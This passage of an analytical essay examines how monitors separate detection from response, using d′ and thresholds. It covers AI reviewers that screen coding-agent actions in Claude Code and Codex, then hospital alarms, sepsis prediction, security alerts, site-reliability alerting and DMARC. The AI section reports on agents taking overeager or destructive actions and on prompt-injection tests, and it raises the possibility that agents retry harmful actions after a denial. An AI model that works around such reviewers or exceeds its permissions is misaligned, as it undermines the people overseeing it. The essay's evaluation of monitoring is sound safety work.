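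In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had given the classifier more context, including whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. On synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This later improvement is harder to interpret because Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the two versions. If false alarms had risen from 0.4% to 0.9%, d′ would be unchanged and the classifier would only have become more likely to block.

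Some evidence counts against that reading. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Lowering the threshold on the same scores would still catch every attack the old version caught. Some of the new misses could be random variation between runs, but the added context should also help a classifier distinguish a routine push from a leak.

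### OpenAI's figures count decisions

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Both figures measure the reviewer's responses, not its assessment of how risky the actions were.

If the reviewer's denials of the other 0.9% of real requests were all false alarms, its hit rate of 90.3% would give a d′ of 3.7, almost the same as the 3.6 for Claude Code. Users had approved these requests, but people often approve commands without reading them closely, so some of the denials may have been correct. The synthetic actions may also be easier or harder to judge than Anthropic's real ones, so the similar results don't mean that the two reviewers are equally good.

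The 90.3% leaves nearly one synthetic overeager action in ten approved. The reviewer's own fields could show why.

| Risk level given | Authorisation given | What probably went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | The reviewer did not recognise the danger |
| High | High | The reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged consent |
| High | Low | The reviewer judged both correctly, but the outcome did not follow from them |

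Better evidence or a better model might fix the first error. The second needs stricter instructions about consent. The third should disappear if ordinary software, not the model, determines the outcome from the two ratings. Trębacz and colleagues publish only the total, so readers can't tell which fix OpenAI needs.

In prompt injection, text from outside the conversation contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. Trębacz and colleagues report in a footnote that the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic cases that involved running hostile code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. The reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, they say, and the researchers often agreed. The test set's labels may have been too strict, or the reviewer's threshold for serious harm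 too high, but such cases aren't detection failures.

The approval rate also depends on which actions are counted. Trębacz and colleagues give an "effective" approval rate of 99.93% for all actions, including those inside the sandbox that the reviewer never read. In their illustration, about 7% of actions went to review. The reviewer did not approve 0.9% of those, or about 0.06% of all actions. If OpenAI enlarged the sandbox, the effective approval rate would probably rise even if the reviewer stayed the same.

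OpenAI reports that the reviewer had a 96.1% success rate on MonitoringBench, a set of difficult attacks, where success means the reviewer would reject at least one action in a run. This can't be compared with the 99.1% approval rate, which is measured per request. The matching false-alarm rate would be the share of harmless runs with at least one denial. If a harmless run contained 50 reviewed actions and each had an independent 0.9% chance of denial, that share would be 36%.

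Attack success rates measure detection even less directly, because they also depend on whether the agent follows the attacker's instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try prompt injections against both products. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded without a reviewer and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. With Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, none of 720 attempts succeeded. But without a reviewer, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against those models, which is less than one in 720. The result is good for users, but it provides almost no evidence about how well the classifier works. Anthropic was also comparing its own product with a competitor's, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

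### When a refusal costs only one retry

When the reviewer denies an action in Codex or Claude Code, the agent receives the reason and the session continues, but the agent may not work around the denial. OpenAI tells Codex to stop and ask the user if it can't find a materially safer alternative. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable way to continue after more than half of denials.

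At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. A system that ended the session at every alarm would therefore interrupt most long tasks. If the system instead gives the agent a reason for the block and lets it continue, a false alarm usually leads to just one retry.

When false alarms cost less, a lower threshold is justified. In the 100,000-action example with no reviewers on duty, blocking a harmless action cost $257 more than logging it, while blocking a bad action averted $955 more in harm. If a denial with a reason cut the $257 to $10 and left the $955 unchanged, the threshold could be lower.

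| | Cost of a false block | Best threshold | Bad actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Net benefit a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block without a reason | $257 | 3.4 | 36 | 38 | about $24,000 |
| Denial with a reason | $10 | 2.3 | 76 | 1,120 | about $62,000 |

The monitor is the same in both rows, with a d′ of 3. The hit rate rises from 36% to 76% because the operator can now tolerate about 30 times as many false alarms. Only the response has improved, but the published hit rates would look like a large advance in detection.

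The benefit would be smaller if agents often responded to a correct denial by trying something equally harmful. A reviewer that catches 83% of bad attempts, judging each one independently, would catch three in a row only 57% of the time. Both products reduce this risk by stopping the agent after three denials in a row. If no person is available to ask, Claude Code ends the process.

Those limits can also make minor false alarms disruptive, because false alarms tend to come in groups. If they were independent, three in a row would almost never happen at a rate of 0.4%. Anthropic notes that repeated denials for one destination usually mean that the classifier lacks context, for instance because nobody has listed a company server as trusted. The agent may need that server repeatedly. Adding it to the list removes the whole group of false alarms, whereas raising the threshold would let through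 bad actions elsewhere.

Claude Code lets the user mark a denied action for retry. Codex lets the user approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse. These overrides provide some evidence of false alarms that a silent block would hide. This evidence is imperfect because a user in a hurry may override a correct denial, and a user has little reason to look at an incorrect denial if the agent finds another way to do the task.

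Some blocks involve no judgement about the action. If the classifier's answer is unusable, Claude Code blocks the action but leaves it out of the list of recent denials. When a review times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Counting these blocks as flags would raise the measured false-alarm rate whenever the review service had technical trouble.

### Cheap checks, costly checks and calibrated scores

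Claude Code's classifier is a cascade, in which a filter checks every call and only the calls it flags go on to a reasoning stage that uses more compute. Of Anthropic's 10,000 harmless calls, the filter flagged 850, and the reasoning stage cleared about 810 of those. If reasoning took ten times as much compute as the filter, the cascade would use an average of 1.85 times the filter's compute per call, compared with 10 times for reasoning about every call.

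The filter needs a low threshold for flagging actions, because the reasoning stage never reads the actions the filter misses and so can't catch them. A low threshold also makes sense because a needless second check uses only a little computing and adds a short delay, while a missed action may do lasting damage.

InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes RADAR, which Meta uses to automatically accept low-risk changes to its code after safety checks, a risk score and a language model's review.

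A cascade with graded scores can divide cases more finely. *CATWAY* (2026) sets two thresholds for a robot that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. In the simplest case, the robot acts if its confidence that the instruction is clear is above the upper threshold, refuses if it is below the lower one, and otherwise asks. The paper derives both thresholds from the severity of the possible mistakes, so the rule works as intended only if the robot's confidence is calibrated.

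*Bellman Language Models* (2026) proves that an error in a probability estimate does no harm unless a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the truth. Its example comes from Mozilla's software tests, where a failure means either that a code change broke something or that the test is unreliable. Blaming the test loses two hours of work if the change was at fault. Withdrawing the change loses one hour if it wasn't. Asking a person takes 15 minutes either way. To minimize the expected loss of time, the system should blame the test if the probability of a bad change is below 12.5%, withdraw the change if it is above 75%, and ask a person in between.

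An estimate of 30% that should have been 50% makes no difference, because either score sends the case to a person. An estimate of 80% that should have been 70% causes a needless withdrawal, but the expected loss is only three minutes. An operator with few labelled cases should therefore use them to check scores near the thresholds.

A harder problem arises if the policy changes the score. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, asked language models for the probability that a proposed code change was faulty and varied only the stated losses from wrong decisions, which shouldn't affect that probability. Vaughan (2026), in a commentary with the same title, gives the results for 720 code changes and four reviewers. When the stated loss from wrongly accepting a change became ten times the loss from wrongly rejecting one, the average reported probability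 of a fault fell by 6.8, 7.9 and 9.6 percentage points for three of the reviewers.

The higher penalty for approving a faulty change lowers the threshold at which a reviewer should reject a change from a 50% probability of a fault to about 9%. But the reviewers also lowered their probability estimates, which makes them less cautious and partly offsets the lower threshold. The fourth reviewer's average estimate moved by only 0.1 points, yet it gave exactly the same probability under both policies in just 11.5% of cases. Some of those differences may be ordinary variation between runs, so the average shifts are the more convincing evidence.

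Kudum and colleagues propose asking the model only about risk, and having ordinary code correct the score and weigh how bad each kind of error would be. In their test, this pipeline also used a second model as a monitor, which flagged 54.5% of faulty changes and 35% of good ones (a d′ of 0.5). When accepting a faulty change and rejecting a good one were treated as equally bad, the pipeline accepted 58% to 68% of the changes, depending on the reviewer. When accepting a faulty change was treated as ten times as bad, it rejected all of them. That may be the right decision with evidence this weak. If half the changes were faulty, 41% of those the monitor passed would still be faulty, far above the 9% limit that the ten-to-one weighting implies. Separating the score from the response prevents one from distorting the other, but it can't make up for poor detection.

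*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) has the model calculate whether to act. In its worked example, an event has a probability of 30%, the penalty for a false alarm is 20 and the penalty for a miss is 80. The expected penalty is 14 for acting and 24 for holding back, so the model should act. This is convenient, but an operator who wants to audit the decision still needs to know whether the model would have estimated 30% with different penalties.

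Retraining can change which actions a reviewer allows, even if the policy stays out of the prompt. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) examines what happens when a model is trained on comparisons between pairs of outcomes but keeps the threshold chosen for the original model. If the retrained model gives lower probabilities of a hazard, the old threshold will block fewer dangerous actions, even though nobody has changed the response rule.

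Codex's reviewer is separate from the agent whose actions it reviews, and Vaughan argues that this already separates risk from policy. But the reviewer reads the policy and returns both the risk level and the outcome, so the policy could affect the risk level it assigns. The same could happen in Claude Code, where the fixed text and policy slots end up in one prompt. An OpenAI customer could check for this by running the same stored requests under two policies. The risk levels should stay the same even where the outcomes differ. The test is harder for Claude Code, because a changed verdict could come from the new policy or from a different reading of the command, and only the classifier's written reasoning might show which.

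## Field studies of hospital alarms and security alerts

A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a reading such as heart rate crosses a set limit. A hospital can change which readings set off an alarm, and how soon, without changing the sensor. Several hospitals have done this on working wards and counted the alarms before and after.

### Fewer alarms from the same sensors

Monitors on a 24-bed cardiac ward at Boston Medical Center used to sound about 88,000 alarms a week, or one every seven seconds. Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue* reports that the number fell to about 10,000, or one a minute, after the hospital silenced many low-level alarms that needed no immediate response. *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue* (Linson, 2014) reports that only warning alarms had preceded life-threatening heart rhythms, so the hospital upgraded those warnings to crisis alarms, which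 staff must act on at once. Nurses also adjusted the settings to each patient. By contrast, *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that most Israeli hospitals have let only physicians set alarm limits, which delays changes that patients need.

ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, reports that the heart-rhythm and heart-rate alarms that the Boston pilot targeted fell by 89%. A drop that large can't be chance, since it follows almost directly from switching alarms off. The effect on staff is less certain. PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise* quotes the hospital's director of clinical engineering, who observed that staff responded more to the remaining alarms because all of them called for action. This agrees with laboratory findings that people respond more slowly to alarms that are often false, but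 it is one hospital's impression of its own project.

The evidence on safety is weaker still. According to PatientCareLink, physicians agreed unanimously that care had become safer, but the pilot lasted only six weeks, or 1,008 patient-days if every bed was full. Even if no patient was harmed by a missing alarm in that time, the true rate could, by the rule of three, be as high as about 3 cases per 1,000 patient-days, or 26 a year on that ward.

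A smaller reduction may not change how staff respond. In the intensive care unit described in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, new default settings and a training session cut the targeted alarms by 24%, but how nurses viewed and handled alarms did not improve. The unit also tightened the limit on early heartbeats per minute, and those alarms rose from 3,233 to 5,330.

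Hospitals often make several kinds of change and call them all alarm reduction. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* lists three that one intensive care unit made between 2014 and 2016.

| Reading | Old setting | New setting | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early heartbeats | Audible alarm | Silent message on the screen | The response |
| Low blood oxygen | Alarm below 90% | Alarm below 88% | The threshold |
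| Low blood oxygen | Sound after 10 seconds | Sound after 15 seconds | The response time, and the evidence behind the alarm |

Only the first change keeps every flag. A nurse can still see the early heartbeats on the screen, and a researcher can still count them. After the second change, the monitor no longer flags a patient whose oxygen falls to 89%, and someone would have to search the stored readings to find the case.

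### What a delay removes

*Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care* (Görges, 2011) includes a study of alarm delays that Görges first published with two colleagues in 2009. An observer spent 200 hours in the rooms of 22 intensive care patients on ventilators and logged 1,214 alarms, about six an hour. For 23% of the alarms, staff took some relevant action within five minutes. Half of all alarms lasted 17 seconds or less, and a third stopped by themselves with no staff in the room.

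Görges used these durations to calculate how a delay would have affected the number of alarms. Requiring a reading to stay abnormal for 14 seconds before the alarm sounded would have eliminated 51% of the 934 alarms that led to no action. A 19-second delay would have eliminated 67%, though nobody tried either delay on patients.

Görges also proposes that the system recognise when staff are washing or repositioning a patient, cleaning the mouth or suctioning the airway. These tasks caused 152 ventilator alarms that needed no action. The 19-second delay alone would cut the 934 alarms to about 307. Recognising the tasks as well would cut them to 274, only 33 fewer, because most of the alarms these tasks cause end within 19 seconds.

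The share of alarms that lead to action would rise from 23% to 51% if neither measure removed a useful alarm, but that assumption is doubtful. In about 200 of the 280 cases in which staff acted, the alarm had already stopped. Some of those alarms were probably shorter than 19 seconds, so with a 19-second delay nobody would have heard them.

Another problem is that Görges labelled alarms by how staff responded. An alarm was "ineffective" if no qualified person came, and "ignored" if a qualified person was present but took no action. If nobody answered an alarm for a patient in real trouble, that alarm would count as needless, and a delay that hid it would look like an improvement. The observer had originally marked each alarm as true, true but irrelevant, or false, which would have avoided this problem. But the observer was not a clinician, so the researchers replaced those judgements with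 the staff's responses.

With a 19-second delay, a true alarm sounds 19 seconds late if the abnormal reading lasts that long, and doesn't sound at all if it ends sooner. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* reports that sounding an alarm only for episodes of 10 seconds or more would have removed 85% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. The researchers recommend making this setting available because the longer episodes call for treatment or a note in the patient's record. The monitor had detected the shorter episodes correctly, but they didn't warrant alerting a nurse.

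Pierson (2009), in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, a physician's commentary on the delay study, suggests that a delay might be safe if alarms for a stopped heart or stopped breathing still sounded at once. A delay does little good for infusion pumps, because their alarms continue until someone attends to them, and 83% of them led to action. When infusion and feeding pumps are excluded, the share of alarms that led to action falls from 23% to about 13%.

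Delaying an alarm changes what the monitor detects as well as how it responds. The delay shows whether the reading stays abnormal, which can separate true alarms from false ones better than the original limit did. A hospital that introduces a delay should measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate again, as it would for a new detector.

### Whether quieter wards are as safe

Most of these studies compare a ward before and after a change. Alarm counts depend on how ill the patients are, and a hospital is likely to act when the noise is at its worst, so some improvement might have happened anyway. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications and found the effects of alarm changes on safety uncertain. A German programme in the review lowered sound levels modestly, but the benefit was smaller when researchers accounted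 for workload, and it was less durable at follow-up.

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, another review from 2026, cites an American project that adjusted the alarm limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15%. Alarms that needed no action fell by 43% "without compromising patient safety". The strength of that safety claim depends on how many patients the project followed and how thoroughly it checked for harm.

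*Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, a 2026 study of 115 nurses, compared nurses who received a reminder tool with nurses who did not. Those who received the tool answered alarms about 15% to 23% faster, while the others did not improve. The researchers did not assign nurses at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of pressure pads that sound an alarm when a patient at risk of falling gets up. All 18 wards, in Melbourne, began with their usual alarms. Pairs of wards then switched to using few alarms or none in randomly chosen months, and the wards still waiting to switch served as a comparison. Hospital representatives had decided in advance that the alarms would be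 worth their cost only if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 bed days, compared with a usual rate of about 10 falls.

| Change from usual practice | Extra falls per 1,000 bed days, raw averages | Extra falls, adjusted for ward and month | Upper confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few alarms | 1.21 | 0.22 | 2.00 |
| No alarms | 0.37 | 0.90 | 3.68 |

Using few alarms narrowly met the hospitals' standard, but the trial could not rule out an unacceptable increase on wards told to use none. Without adjustment for the comparison group, the raw averages would have made cutting back on alarms look more than five times as harmful.

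The trial removed the sensor along with the alarm, so it tests the value of detection and response together. Pu and colleagues cite earlier research in which 52% of activations were false, a detection problem. In the same research, nurses who were not already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to arrive. A patient can easily fall in that time, so even a pad with perfect detection might prevent few falls.

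The trial has weaknesses too. Only about 8% to 10% of patients lost an alarm, so any effect on them is hard to see in a ward's total. Wards told to use no alarms complied in only 29 of 45 ward-months. A hospital with a stricter standard than 2 falls per 1,000 bed days could read the same numbers as a reason to keep its alarms.

### A sepsis model that no alarm setting could repair

Changing how a system responds to a model's scores does little good if the scores hardly separate real cases from the rest. In 2018 the hospital records software company Epic Systems released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it independently in 2021. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, they found that the model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.63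 and flagged 33% of sepsis cases, and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an area of 0.63 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. Together the three figures imply that about 7% of patients had sepsis. With d′ and this rate, we can estimate the results other thresholds would have produced for every 1,000 patients.

| Hit rate | Patients with sepsis flagged | Patients without sepsis flagged | Precision |
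|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (reported) | 23 | 169 | 12% |
| 60% | 42 | 386 | 10% |
| 80% | 56 | 600 | 9% |

The monitor raises between 11 and 15 false alarms for each additional patient with sepsis it detects. Even if the hospital sent the alerts to a different nurse or showed them silently, about seven of every eight would still be wrong at the reported threshold, and the monitor would still miss two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

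The result held at more than one hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies with 922,754 cases and finds an area under the curve of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Results varied widely between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

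Epic released a second version in 2022, built on a different kind of model, which each hospital can tune to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient stays in four American health systems. For each health system, they chose the threshold that gave a 60% hit rate. The d′ column is calculated from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

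| Health system | Share of patients with sepsis | Threshold (0 to 100) | False-alarm rate | Precision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% | 1.2 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% | 1.4 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% | 1.8 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% | 2.0 |

The model separates patients with sepsis from those without it better at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but its precision is lower at MetroHealth, where sepsis is much rarer. The thresholds don't transfer between hospitals either. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

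The hospitals kept calculating the first version's scores in the background without showing them to staff, so Wong and colleagues could compare both versions on the same patients. The new version was better at detection at every site and every threshold. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version.

Wong and colleagues also simulated changing the response so that each alert silenced further alerts for the same patient for eight hours. This substantially reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours, or 4 to 8 to find one that would begin at any later point in the hospital stay. This precision may be good enough for putting a patient on a watchlist, but hardly for calling a doctor to the bedside.

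Changing the threshold or the response cannot prevent some misses. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers the hit rate from 60% to about 42%. Faster lab results might help these patients more than a better model would.

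The alerts may also have influenced the labels. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Since staff received only the new version's alerts, this bias would favour it over the old one. However, the recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably when the hospitals switched versions, which suggests the bias was small. The opposite error, in which a patient has sepsis but nobody treats it, is harder to check, and the study would not count such a patient as a miss.

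### What security analysts call a false positive

Companies employ analysts in security operations centres to examine alerts about possible attacks on their networks. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21, from seven centres. The title comes from an analyst who said that 99% of the alarms were false positives but the team still had to look at them.

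The researchers found that analysts used the term for two different things. In a false alarm, no security-related event has taken place. In what one analyst called a "benign trigger", the tool has correctly detected what it was set up to find, but the finding has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may report every computer with an outdated and vulnerable version of Java. A company that needs that version for its older systems already knows about those computers and chooses to ignore the alert. The hospital study's label "true but irrelevant" describes much the same thing.

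Suppose that 1,000 alerts include 10 attacks, 790 benign triggers and 200 false alarms. The tool found what its rules describe in 800 cases, though a buyer who saw only the 99% false-positive share might conclude that it is nearly useless. Rewriting the rules could remove the 200 false alarms. The 790 benign triggers call for a different response, such as a log entry for computers on a list of known exceptions. Deleting the rule would be a mistake, because an attacker could still exploit the old Java version.

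Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most supposed false positives are benign triggers. They base this on what analysts said rather than on a count of alerts, and they recruited their mostly British participants through their own contacts. Estimates of how many alerts are real also varied widely, with one survey participant saying 1 in 100 and another 50 in 200. Distinguishing benign triggers from false positives is useful even if the proportions are wrong.

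Some alerts are hard to classify. One customer sold a piece of furniture that the analyst took to be a drop-down table. Every sale set off an alert for a database attack, because "drop table" is a command that deletes part of a database. The rule had matched the words it was written to find, so the alert resembles a benign trigger. But nobody had sent a database command, and a better rule would check for one. The centre couldn't switch the rule off because it also guards against real attacks.

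Another analyst's team was puzzled when a customer's network went quiet on a Friday, then realised that the customer kept different working hours. Giving the detector the customer's calendar would stop it flagging quiet Fridays and raise its d′, whereas adding an exception to the response rule would spare the analysts the same alerts but leave d′ unchanged. Anyone comparing two security tools therefore needs to know which exceptions each operator has added, and whether they are in the detector or the response rule.

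Analysts have their own threshold for passing on an alarm, and pressure from customers can lower it. Some of the centres that Alahmadi and colleagues visited monitor other companies' networks for a fee. An engineer at one of these centres said that most analysts are afraid not to pass an alarm on, and others described the threat of fines. Because the customer decides what to do about each alarm, an analyst loses little by reporting too many but may lose the contract by missing an attack. A customer who switches providers and then receives more alarms therefore can't conclude that the new provider detects more.

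## How operators change a response without changing detection

Engineers who run websites, email systems and payment networks often have to change how they respond to alerts, and they have recorded what they learned in manuals and technical standards. These documents contain few measurements, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how well each remedy works.

### When to page someone, open a ticket or keep a log

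In *Alerting on SLOs*, Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running, judge alerts by four measures. Precision and recall apply to significant events instead of single cases. Detection time is how long the system takes to send an alert, and reset time is how long the alert continues after the problem ends.

Google's example is a service that should answer 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days. The other 0.1% is the service's error budget, which a total outage would use up in 43 minutes. An event is significant if it uses a large part of that budget. Operators can apply many different alert rules to the same count of failed requests.

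| Rule for sending an alert | Time to detect a total outage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.1% of requests failed in the last 10 minutes | 0.6 seconds | Up to 144 alerts a day from a service that still meets its target |
| More than 0.1% failed in the last 36 hours | 2 minutes 10 seconds | The alert continues for 36 hours |
| The failure rate stayed above 0.1% for an hour | 1 hour | By then, a total outage has used 140% of the month's budget |
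| More than 3.6% failed in the last hour | 2 minutes 10 seconds | A slightly lower rate uses the whole budget in 20.5 hours without an alert |
| More than 1.44% failed in both the last hour and the last 5 minutes | 52 seconds | Slower failures need further rules with longer windows |

The third rule delays alerts, much as some hospitals delay bedside alarms. Google advises against this rule because the delay is the same for a total outage as for a trivial one, and because even a brief recovery restarts the delay. With a 10-minute delay, a service that failed completely for 5 minutes out of every 10 would never set off an alert.

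Sending the same alert to a ticket queue instead of a pager changes only the response, whereas measuring errors over a longer window changes detection. As a starting point, Google suggests paging an engineer when a service uses 2% of its monthly error budget in one hour or 5% in six hours, and opening a ticket when it uses 10% in three days.

Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering allows a monitoring system only three kinds of output. An alert means a person must act immediately. A ticket means a person must act, but can wait a few days without causing damage. A log entry is kept for diagnosis, and nobody reads it unless something else prompts them to. An engineer on call should have to handle at most two events per 8-to-12-hour shift, which leaves time to fix each problem and learn from it.

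In the 100,000-action example, limiting pages to four or five a day would require a paging threshold of about 4.7, compared with 4 for a block. Nearly all of those pages would be about bad actions the system had already blocked, so few would justify waking anyone. Paging someone would make more sense when a harmful action has already run, or when one account causes many blocks in a short time. The right tier therefore depends on both the case's score and what a person can still do about it.

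Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends that every alert that pages an engineer require urgent, intelligent action. It describes a team that ran Bigtable, one of Google's storage systems, and received so many alerts that it often missed the few problems that affected users. The team switched off its email alerts and temporarily relaxed its performance target, which gave it time to repair the underlying faults.

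Of those two steps, only stopping the emails left detection unchanged, since the system could still measure slow requests in the same way. The new target replaced the average response time with the time that three quarters of requests met, so a slowdown confined to the slowest quarter no longer counted. Google considers the trade worthwhile but gives no figures. Both chapters come from the first edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, which the company has since completely rewritten, so Google's current practice may differ.

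### Separate programs for detection and notification

Prometheus, a widely used monitoring system, divides the work between two programs. The Prometheus server checks each alert rule against its measurements and sends out an alert when the rule's condition holds. The second program, which Prometheus' *Alertmanager* describes, handles notifications in four ways:

- Routing sends an alert to the right recipient, for example by email or pager.
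- Grouping combines similar alerts. If hundreds of copies of a service lose contact with a database, the engineer gets one page that still shows which copies are affected.
- Inhibition holds back some notifications while a related alert is active. If a whole cluster of machines is unreachable, nobody needs a separate message about each machine.
- Silencing stops notifications that match a description for a set time.

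None of these changes affects how the server evaluates its rules, so an engineer can silence an alert during planned repairs and later count how often its condition was met.

The two parts can come from different products. Grafana, another monitoring system, evaluates rules with its own program so that it can work with more data sources, but sends notifications through Alertmanager. An operator could likewise replace an AI monitor and keep the program that assigns cases to reviewers, or do the reverse.

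The separation is incomplete because the alert rule contains the threshold and, in Google's examples, a label that marks the alert as a page or a ticket. An engineer who raises the threshold to get fewer pages also reduces the number of recorded alerts, whereas a silence would have left them on record. The engineer can recover the missing alerts later by applying the old threshold to the stored measurements. An AI monitor's raw scores can serve the same purpose.

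Alertmanager can also limit the number of active alerts with the same name. Once the limit is reached, it drops new alerts and counts them, but by default the count does not show which alerts were dropped. An AI operator with a full review queue should at least keep such a count, and preferably the cases themselves. Otherwise, misconduct will appear low on days when the queue overflowed.

### Check results and handling in email authentication

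Anyone can write an email that appears to come from a bank. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) lets the owner of a domain such as example.com ask other mail systems to check messages that use that domain. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, published the current version in three documents on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

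Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, set out the core procedure:

1. A message arrives with an example.com address in its "From" line. The receiving system looks up the policy that the owner of example.com has published.
2. The receiver applies two older checks. SPF tests whether the sending server may send mail for a domain, and DKIM verifies a digital signature.
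3. The receiver compares the domain that passed either check with the one in the "From" line. If at least one matches, the message passes DMARC. Otherwise it fails.
4. For failures, the owner's policy is "none" (no preference), "quarantine" (treat the message as suspicious) or "reject" (the use of the name is not valid).
5. The receiver chooses what to do with the message. It must not reject a message only because the owner's policy is "reject", since legitimate messages sometimes fail the check.
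6. The receiver sends the domain owner a report, normally once a day.

The domain owner can change the policy from "none" to "reject" without affecting how any receiver performs the check. A pass shows only that the owner authorised the use of its domain name. The message may still be unsafe, and the receiver may still block it as spam.

*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) Aggregate Reporting* (Brotman) specifies separate fields in the report for the policy the owner published, the results of the two checks, and the disposition, which is the result of applying the policy. If a message fails and the receiver departs from the published policy, the report must include a reason. The receiver must report the original check results even if it overrode them, so a receiver that delivers a failed message cannot record it as a pass.

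Here is an invented report for a company whose policy is "quarantine". A real one identifies servers only by their network addresses.

| Sending server | Messages | DKIM | SPF | Disposition | Reason for override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own | 9,000 | Pass | Pass | Pass | |
| A mailing list | 200 | Fail | Fail | None | Mailing list |
| The company's billing supplier | 150 | Fail | Fail | Quarantine | |
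| Unknown | 300 | Fail | Fail | Quarantine | |

If the unknown server sent only forgeries, the check failed 350 of 9,350 legitimate messages, a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. The response harmed only 150 of the legitimate messages, or 1.6%. The company can see that its supplier needs to sign messages properly, which is a better remedy than weakening the policy for everyone. A report that gave only the 450 quarantined messages would omit the 200 that failed the check but got through.

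DMARC reports have two gaps that an AI operator should avoid. Some receivers refuse a message after the SPF check alone, before they read the "From" line, and such messages never appear in a report. If a domain owner changes its policy during the day, one report may also list the new policy beside dispositions that followed the old one. Brotman accepts this mismatch because policies seldom change and closer tracking would be a large burden across the internet. An operator with a single system can easily record the version of the response rule with every case.

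Herr and Levine recommend that organisations whose staff write to mailing lists move to "reject" slowly. They say the domain owner should first publish "none" for at least a month, then "quarantine" for at least as long, and compare the dispositions. In test mode, the owner asks receivers to apply the policy one level below the published one, so "reject" has the effect of "quarantine".

The earlier version also let owners request the stricter treatment for a percentage of failing messages. The new standard drops this option because receivers usually applied percentages other than 0 and 100 inaccurately, and their errors varied widely. A gradual rollout therefore needs a check that the system treats the intended share of cases.

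Changing the policy eventually changed the mail being checked. After large email providers began to publish "reject" policies, mailing lists started rewriting the "From" line so that their messages would pass. Herr and Levine report that all mailing-list software has adopted a workaround like this over the past ten years. This mail would pass more often even if every receiver's check stayed the same.

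### Trying a response without applying it

A "none" policy with reports is a form of shadow mode, in which a system records what a rule would do without doing it. Web browsers offer another form through a standard called Content Security Policy. A website sends the browser a list of permitted sources for scripts, images and other content, and the browser blocks everything else. In report-only mode, the browser checks the same kind of list and reports each violation, but loads the content anyway. A site can enforce its current list and test a stricter one on the same visit. Each report has a disposition field that shows whether the browser was enforcing the list or only reporting.

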